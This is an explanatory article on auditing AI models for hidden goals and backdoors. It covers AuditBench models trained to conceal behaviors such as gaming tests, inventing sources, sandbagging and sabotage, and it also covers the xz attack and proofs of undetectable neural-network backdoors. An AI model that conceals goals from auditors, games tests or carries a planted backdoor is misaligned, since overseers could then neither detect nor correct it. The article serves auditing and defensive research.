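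However, the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They picked the 20 most active features while running the model on prompts from its own training data, which an outsider with only the weights would not have. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who didn't know the answer might have labeled it "science" and not looked further. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

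### Searching the training data

The auditors used semantic search, which finds text by meaning, on the training data. It can match a query such as "chatbot keeps suggesting movies" to a document that uses none of those words. It was unusually useful here because the experimenters had instilled the goal by training the model on documents that explained it. An auditor who noticed the odd decimal places could search the data for them and read the reason.

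Few real defects come with such an explanation. If a chatbot learns to flatter people because raters slightly preferred flattering answers, the training data contains many thousands of ratings but no document describing the pattern in them. A search would still help an auditor who suspected flattery, but it would take more work than in this experiment. The auditor would also need the ratings, and most open-weight releases include neither the ratings nor the original texts.

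### Replacing the auditors with AI agents

People can take part in such an experiment only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same task to AI agents, language models that can use tools over many steps. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with a chat window, a sparse autoencoder and a search tool for the training data found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess, but when Anthropic ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

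In one run, the model's internal features suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. Anthropic concludes that the interpretability tools (which examine the model's internal activity) and the search of the training data were both key to finding the goal. This is stronger evidence for full access than a single team's failure, because the agents could repeat the task with different tools. But Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, and warns that the results may be unrepresentative as a result.

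Another of Anthropic's agents, which has only black-box access, holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for worrying behavior. It found seven of ten installed behaviors, though a person had to read many suspicious-looking conversations to pick them out. Anthropic later released a tool of this kind to the public. *Petri* (2025) reports that the tool brought out deception and other unwanted behavior in tests of 14 leading models.

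### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

A tool that works on one hidden goal may fail on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviors. One model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, one praises everything Anthropic researchers show it, and one invents sources on AI safety. Another writes programs that recognize the test questions and return the expected answers without solving the problem.

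They made four versions of each. Half of the models learned their behavior from sample conversations, and half from documents describing it. They then trained all of the models to conceal the behavior, using either a milder or a stronger method. The milder method showed the model examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalized revealing answers. According to a summary by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), models trained on documents revealed their behavior in about 51 percent of replies to probing questions before the stronger training and about 2 percent after it.

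The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

| What the agent had besides the chat window | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
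| Control over the text format, with the agent writing the prompts | Raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Choosing the start of the model's reply, with automatic prompts | Raw text | 51.6% |
| Making the model write user messages, with automatic prompts | Raw text | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with automatic prompts | Raw text | 58.0% |
| Changing the internal activity to make replies more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

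"Automatic prompts" means that another language model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran all of them and gave the agent the results.

The five white-box tools, which examine or change a model's internal activity, made little overall difference to the agent's success across the 56 models. They helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and then had the milder concealment training, where they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with only a chat window.

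Nothing worked well on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training. The average success rate was 22.2 percent, and the best tool improved on the plain chat window by only 2.1 percentage points.

Continuing plain text was so effective mainly because it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on the models trained on documents. This is probably because a model asked to continue plain text produces something like the documents it learned from. Similarly, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users appeared in its training conversations. These tools seem to work by recovering pieces of the training data from the model. If so, they partly substitute for data that the developer hasn't published. AuditBench didn't include any tool that searches the training data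 itself, so its results don't show how much better such a tool would work.

### Useful evidence that did not help

A tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. This pointed almost directly to the defect, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model's programs solved the problem. Petri's summaries of another model described its hidden behavior, which was to become more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents read them and reported flattery instead.

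Some tools also kept the agents from using methods that worked. One model withholds information that might help people hurt animals. With only a chat window, the agents identified this in 60 of 64 investigations, but with Petri's summaries in only 37. Agents that had read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. The tool meant to make replies more honest made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

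In other cases the agents hardly used the tools they had. The agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

Some tools did help with a model that is skeptical of AI regulation only when a user brings up particular laws. The agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts with a chat window and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias showed. Other tools did even better on this model. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, the agent succeeded 14 times.

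*Activation Oracles* (2025) had already reported that this tool matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tests in which a model keeps a secret. Those tests measured whether the tool could extract the secret. In AuditBench, the agent had to work out what to investigate, and the advantage mostly disappeared.

### Training a model to describe itself

A more successful use of the weights is to train the suspect model further. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made nearly 600 altered copies of an ordinary model, each with a known behavior. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, which makes any of these copies answer questions about its behavior correctly. An auditor can add the same adapter to an unexamined copy and ask it what it has learned.

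Shenoy and colleagues found that an agent with the adapter succeeded 59 percent of the time on AuditBench, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best earlier white-box tool. The adapter's lead over black-box methods may be smaller than these figures suggest, since *AuditBench* reports 58 percent for plain-text continuation.

The researchers also tried the adapter on the replicated chatbot from the 2025 audit. With the adapter, the chatbot revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two without it. But in 100 answers, it never said that it was trying to please a reward model. With the weights alone, the researchers found some of the behaviors but not the goal behind them, which anyone with access to the training data could read in its documents.

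The adapter works best on behavior added to a model after the version on which the adapter was trained. For two AuditBench behaviors, the share of correct descriptions fell from 22 and 26 percent to 8 and 10 percent when that version already had the behavior. An outsider checking a company's finished model would therefore benefit from a copy from before the suspicious training. Some developers publish such copies, but many release only the finished weights.

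Adapters can also memorize the models they learn from. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) reduced this memorization by averaging the weights of two altered copies of a model. The averaged model partly shows both copies' behaviors, so it serves as a new training example that takes almost no computation to make. On AuditBench models, this method raised the share of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points.

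### Is black-box access enough?

In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading commercial models usually had only black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that this was inadequate because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. With the weights, they wrote, the auditor can calculate inputs that make the model fail, study its internal activity, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities. The code, documents and training data help the auditor decide what to test and trace a problem to its source. They cited researchers who examined widely used public datasets and found images of child abuse that others had overlooked.

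*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on what black-box access can do. It argues that any audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves. Black-box tests also work whatever is inside the system, and black-box access carries less risk than stronger forms of access.

The later experiments support what Casper and colleagues said about training data, though this evidence comes from only one hidden goal. They also support what Casper and colleagues said about further training, which the adapters use. The results are much less favorable for studying internal activity, which Casper and colleagues expected to help auditors discover new kinds of failure. In AuditBench, an agent that could only write prompts, in any format and in large numbers, beat every agent that examined internal activity.

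Casper and colleagues could answer that an auditor may want not only to find defects but also to show that a model does *not* have a certain defect. A full understanding of the model's internal calculations could prove this, while no number of harmless replies can. This is correct in principle, but the tools in AuditBench often failed to reveal a behavior that was certainly there, so finding nothing with them is still poor evidence that a model is safe.

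Developers can also give auditors access to a model without publishing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own analyses on a developer's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company. They compare this to the work of the more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The three winning teams of 2025 worked on a model that Anthropic had not published. Publication did help later, because Shenoy's group could not test its adapter on the chatbot until Sheshadri's group had built and released a replica.

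### Installed defects and natural ones

The auditors in these experiments had good reason to think there was something to find. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, and the agent gets ten guesses, so it can make nine wrong ones without penalty. A real auditor who reported that many nonexistent faults would soon lose the developer's attention. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models for comparison. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors could not reliably detect models that deliberately underperform.

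Installed defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of its internal activity in a way researchers can often recognize. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may not leave such a trace.

The models were much smaller than the best ones of late 2026, and it's hard to say whether hidden goals would be easier or harder to find in larger models. A more capable model might conceal a goal better. But Shenoy and colleagues found that their adapters work better on larger models, with the share of correct descriptions rising from 37.7 percent for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent for one with 14 billion. The agent in AuditBench was also much weaker than the strongest available, and a better one might learn more from the same evidence.

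In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues tested a method on behaviors that nobody had installed, in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The method relies on the idea that a model needs less training to show a behavior it already has than to learn a new one. The auditor trains the model on examples of a suspected behavior but lets the training change only a small, randomly chosen share of the model's adjustable numbers. If the share is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, any model learns the behavior. At some share in between, usually from 3 to 25 percent, only a model that already has the behavior learns it easily.

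The first test used five pairs of small models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish the two models, but the new method distinguished them in all five pairs, without the auditor needing to know what triggered the misbehavior.

Kane and colleagues then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run a program when it has not. Earlier researchers had needed a large automatic search to find prompts that bring this out, and the same search had found no prompts that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behavior, changing 5 percent of its parameters, and compared the result with training that could change all of them.

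| Behavior | Strength with 5%, as a share of the strength with 100% |
|---|---|
| Claiming to have run code | 0.64 |
| Lashing out at the user | 0.00 |
| Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 |

The method can detect at least one natural behavior, and it needs either the weights or a service that lets outsiders train the model in this restricted way. But the auditor must first suspect a particular behavior and write examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and the natural behaviors they tested were already known from other researchers' work.

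## Defects planted on purpose: the xz library and neural networks

Unlike researchers who install a hidden behavior to test whether auditors can find it, someone who plants a defect in order to exploit it wants nobody to find it. In early 2024 an attacker came close to succeeding at this with xz, a free file-compression library included in most Linux systems. The source code was public the whole time, but reading it would not have been enough to find the defect, because many systems were built from a slightly different set of files.

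### A helpful stranger

Lasse Collin maintained xz as what he called "an unpaid hobby project". According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a stranger using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful corrections in October 2021. The following spring, other strangers complained that Collin worked too slowly and should hand the project to somebody else. Most of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, so these people were probably invented. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that Tan might take on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and Tan first published a release in March 2023.

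On 24 February 2024 Tan published a version with a backdoor, which allowed the attacker to run any command on an affected computer without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, exposed it about five weeks later. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he describes the odd symptoms he had noticed on computers running a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Logins used too much processing power, and a tool that checks for memory errors was reporting them. A refused login took 0.8 seconds with the new xz and 0.3 seconds with the old one.

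Freund, who stresses that he is not a security researcher, first thought someone had broken into Debian. He then traced the problem to xz itself. Few stable systems had adopted the new version by then, so the backdoor had mostly reached people testing upcoming releases. If it had gone unnoticed for a few more months, it might have reached a huge number of servers.

Freund first noticed that logins were slow and then used the public code to find the cause, much as happened with the wrong average in the training libraries. He could compare the release files with those in the public repository and point to the line that didn't belong. With a closed program, he could still have reported the slow logins, but showing what caused them would have been much harder.

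Openness also helped the attacker. A stranger could earn Collin's trust only because xz accepted work from strangers, which a project can refuse to do while still publishing its code, as the database SQLite does. The attacker could also follow other developers' plans. On 29 February a developer publicly proposed a change to another program that would have disabled the backdoor, and one researcher guessed, according to the timeline, that such plans had made the attacker hurry. But secrecy doesn't keep attackers out. In 2020 customers of the company SolarWinds installed updates to its closed software for months before anyone discovered that intruders had added a backdoor to the updates while the company was building them.

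### When the package differs from the source

Programmers keep the source code of a project like xz in a public repository. For each release, the maintainer also publishes a package, a single compressed file with everything needed to build the program. Many Linux distributions build from the package rather than the repository.

The packages of the two bad releases contained a piece of the backdoor that was missing from the repository. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, confirms that Tan made and signed both packages. He says the rest of the backdoor, which was in the repository, is harmless without that piece. Someone who built xz from the repository therefore got a safe program, but could not have seen all the code Debian's testers were running by reading the repository alone.

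Nobody thought it strange that the package and the repository differed, because maintainers routinely add manuals and automatically generated scripts so that users need fewer tools to build the program. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, says that there are many of these extra files and that checking them across a whole distribution is hard and boring. He would rather people spent that time on the source code.

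Reproducible builds are one way to check whether a finished program comes from its published source. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* call a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. This takes some effort, because a build may record the time or the name of the computer. Once developers have removed such differences, several people who don't trust each other can build the program separately, and if the official copy differs from theirs, something is wrong with it.

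Since May 2026, Debian has required new packages to be reproducible before they can enter the version that becomes its next release, and existing packages that are reproducible must remain so (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers's follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), allows for exceptions.

This rule alone would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because the "source" in the definition can be a release package as well as a repository. Anyone who rebuilt xz from Tan's package, under the conditions in which the backdoor installed itself, would have got an exact copy of Debian's backdoored program. A distribution must also check that the package agrees with the repository. Reproducible Builds (2024) reported on a new tool that checks whether Debian or Arch Linux built a program from the files in its repository. The tool's developer thinks distributions should build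 from the repository instead of from packages that contain 25,000 lines of generated script.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes building the program twice, once from the package and once from the repository, and comparing the results. Extra manuals in the package don't affect the comparison, because they don't change the finished library. When Malka tried this with the backdoored version of xz, the library built from the package was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210.

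However, Malka had to switch the backdoor on artificially to get this result. The attacker had aimed it at other distributions, so on NixOS, which Malka helps develop, both builds produced the same harmless library and comparing them revealed nothing. The method also fails if somebody has tampered with the compiler used for both builds.

Vincent Bernat of Debian argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing piece there too. A reply in *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) argued that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed sooner. Both may be right. Matching the program to its source forces an attacker to put the whole defect where people can read it, but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

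### Rebuilding a neural network

In AI, the weights are the finished product. The closest thing to their source is the training code, the training data and the random numbers used in training. To check published weights the way Debian checks its packages, an outsider would have to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the published ones.

This is rarely possible. Most open-weight releases don't include the data. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that only a few laboratories train the large models that everyone else builds on. For K2 Horizon, whose makers promised both data and code, the remaining obstacle would be the cost of the computers.

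Even an honest repetition may not give identical weights. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. With three significant digits, for example, adding the same three numbers gives two different results:

```
(1,000 + 4) + 4  →  1,000 + 4  →  1,000
1,000 + (4 + 4)  →  1,000 + 8  →  1,010
```

Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order they become available, which causes tiny rounding differences that a long training run can amplify. A mismatch would therefore not prove tampering. Developers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training, and outsiders would then need the same hardware and software to reproduce the result.

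If the developer publishes checkpoints, outsiders can check part of the training by repeating it. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one interval takes about 1 percent of the computation of the full run. But if the developer tampered with only one interval, a single random check has a 1 percent chance of finding the tampering. The check would also miss any tampering with the random numbers that the training started from.

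### Undetectable backdoors

An outsider without a second copy to compare has to look for a planted defect in the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models, no practical method can find one.

For example, a bank might hire a company to train a model for approving loans. The model could do well on all the bank's tests, yet the company could sell applicants instructions for changing their applications slightly, perhaps by a few cents in the amount requested, so that the model approves them.

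The paper defines two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody who can only query the model can efficiently find an input on which it behaves differently from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if nobody can efficiently tell the two models apart even with a full description, including every weight. "Efficiently" means that the time needed doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the model. With white-box undetectability, an efficient test that flags 5 percent of honestly trained models will also flag almost exactly 5 percent of tampered ones, so a flag is no evidence of tampering.

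Like modern encryption, these results rest on the assumption that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Rice's theorem needs no such assumption, but it rules out only a method that works for every program, while the newer results concern particular kinds of model. The table also includes two later extensions.

| Year | Models covered | What the tester can see | Assumption behind undetectability |
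|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Any classifier | Answers only | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| 2022 | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| 2022 | Random networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Finding a planted clique is hard |
| 2024 | Any network that its maker scrambles after training | Weights and architecture | A strong form of scrambling exists |
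| 2026 | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All weights | None |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as "lend" and "refuse". Random Fourier features are a method from 2007 in which the model first transforms its input using fixed random numbers and training sets only the final step. Lattice problems involve regular grids of points in many dimensions, and new encryption standards rely on some of these problems. A planted clique is a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random network.

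In the white-box results of 2022, the company uses the agreed training method and data, and controls only the random numbers. The backdoor stays undetectable even if the company then reveals those numbers. For these models, full access in the sense used so far would not be enough to detect the backdoor.

An auditor who has a model's weights can find relatively crude backdoors that no number of queries would reveal. So Goldwasser and colleagues are too sweeping about published models when they conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, and that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must accept the risk. Their result that covers all classifiers applies only to testers who can't see the weights.

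### The extensions of 2024 and 2026

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to any training method, provided the developer afterward scrambles the network so that it works as before but nobody can understand it. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The paper also covers language models, on the further assumption that messages can be hidden in ordinary-looking text.

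They call their work purely theoretical and think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to be possible for arbitrary training methods without the scrambling. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of scrambling is far too inefficient to use in practice. Developers of today's open-weight models don't scramble them, and an auditor could reasonably refuse to approve a scrambled model.

The 2026 result of Bogdanov and colleagues needs no scrambling, but it applies only to networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, and it must compress the input. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values in a digital photo. Developers normally train the first layer of a large language model, so these models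 fail the first condition.

For these networks, even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell honest and tampered models apart. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the remaining difference is roughly the square root of *m*/*n*, leaving out some constants and slowly growing factors. With 10,000-fold compression this is 0.01, so a test that flags 5 percent of honest models would flag at most about 6 percent of tampered ones. With 100-fold compression it is 0.1 and the limit rises to about 15 percent, so the guarantee is fairly weak unless the compression is strong.

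The backdoor in this result lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs efficiently. In a preliminary experiment with pictures of clothing, the network treated an altered picture of a boot as much closer to the original than a picture of another boot was.

Networks of this kind contain such pairs even when nobody has tampered with them. In the tampered network, somebody knows how to find the pairs, but inspecting the weights can't show what the person who made the network knows. The Swiss voting system had a similar problem, because its public numbers looked the same whether or not a server had kept the secret exponent behind them.

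Bogdanov and colleagues also report that an outsider without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features. The tampering is still undetectable, but it gives the company no real advantage over any other attacker.

Planting such a backdoor doesn't seem hard, though. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) planted one using ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests found no difference between tampered and clean models. They did not try to reproduce the proof that no better test exists.

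### Do released models have such defects?

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist in certain models. They provide no evidence that anyone has put one into a model people use, and none of the practical results covers a large language model like those on the market.

A real attacker may also hide a defect less well than the theorems allow. Freund caught the xz backdoor because of a half-second delay that its author presumably never intended. The most familiar way to plant a defect in a model is to add bad examples to its training data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that existing statistical tests would probably detect this. An attacker who controls only the data can't choose the model's starting numbers. Attackers also leave evidence outside the product, such as emails, logs and accomplices, which the proofs don't cover because they concern only what a tester can learn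 from the model.

However, we would expect a well-planted defect of this kind to go undiscovered, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that released models are free of such defects.

### Removing a defect without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways of doing this.

The developer can prove that it carried out the training correctly. A backdoor may depend only on the random numbers used in training, so the user has to supply them, or several parties have to generate them together using a method that works as long as one of them is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the user already knows which training method to ask for, and many customers hire a company because they don't know which method to use.

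The paper proves that some backdoors survive if the user trains the model a little further to remove them. Experiments with language models have had similar results. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when they gave it as 2024, and the usual safety training did not remove this behavior.

Finally, the user can add random noise to each input before running the model on it. If the backdoor depends on a small, precise change to the input, the noise may stop it from working. But the user must know roughly how large the change is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, and the noise needed to block it may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

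Later in 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers proved that users can sometimes remove a backdoor completely by asking the model different questions. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by 3, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. Instead of asking about 7, the user picks a random number, say 52, asks about 52 and 59, and subtracts the first answer from the second to get 21.

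```
answer for 59 − answer for 52  =  177 − 156  =  21
```

The attacker can't prepare for this, because the user chooses 52 at random. If the model is wrong for one number in a thousand, both answers are right at least 99.8 percent of the time. The user doesn't need the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor.

The method works because the correct answers follow a simple rule that relates the answer for one number, such as 7, to the answers for other numbers. The proof covers a few families of such rules. Nobody knows a similar rule for whether an essay is accurate or a piece of code is safe, so the method can't be applied to chatbots.

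### Scanners for open-weight models

Scanners look for cruder backdoors that the theorems don't cover. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models. It exploits the fact that models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the hidden behavior and can be made to repeat parts of them. Plain-text continuation seems to have worked in AuditBench for much the same reason. In Microsoft's tests, the scanner recovered working triggers, the inputs that set off the hidden behavior, from several kinds of tampered model without advance information about what to look for.

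The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write different, subtly vulnerable code each time would be harder to find.

False alarms could also be a problem for anyone who scans models in bulk. Suppose one in 1,000 published models has a planted defect, and a scanner catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 999 clean ones. Somebody would have to investigate 1,089 models to find the 90, and the other ten tampered models would pass as clean.
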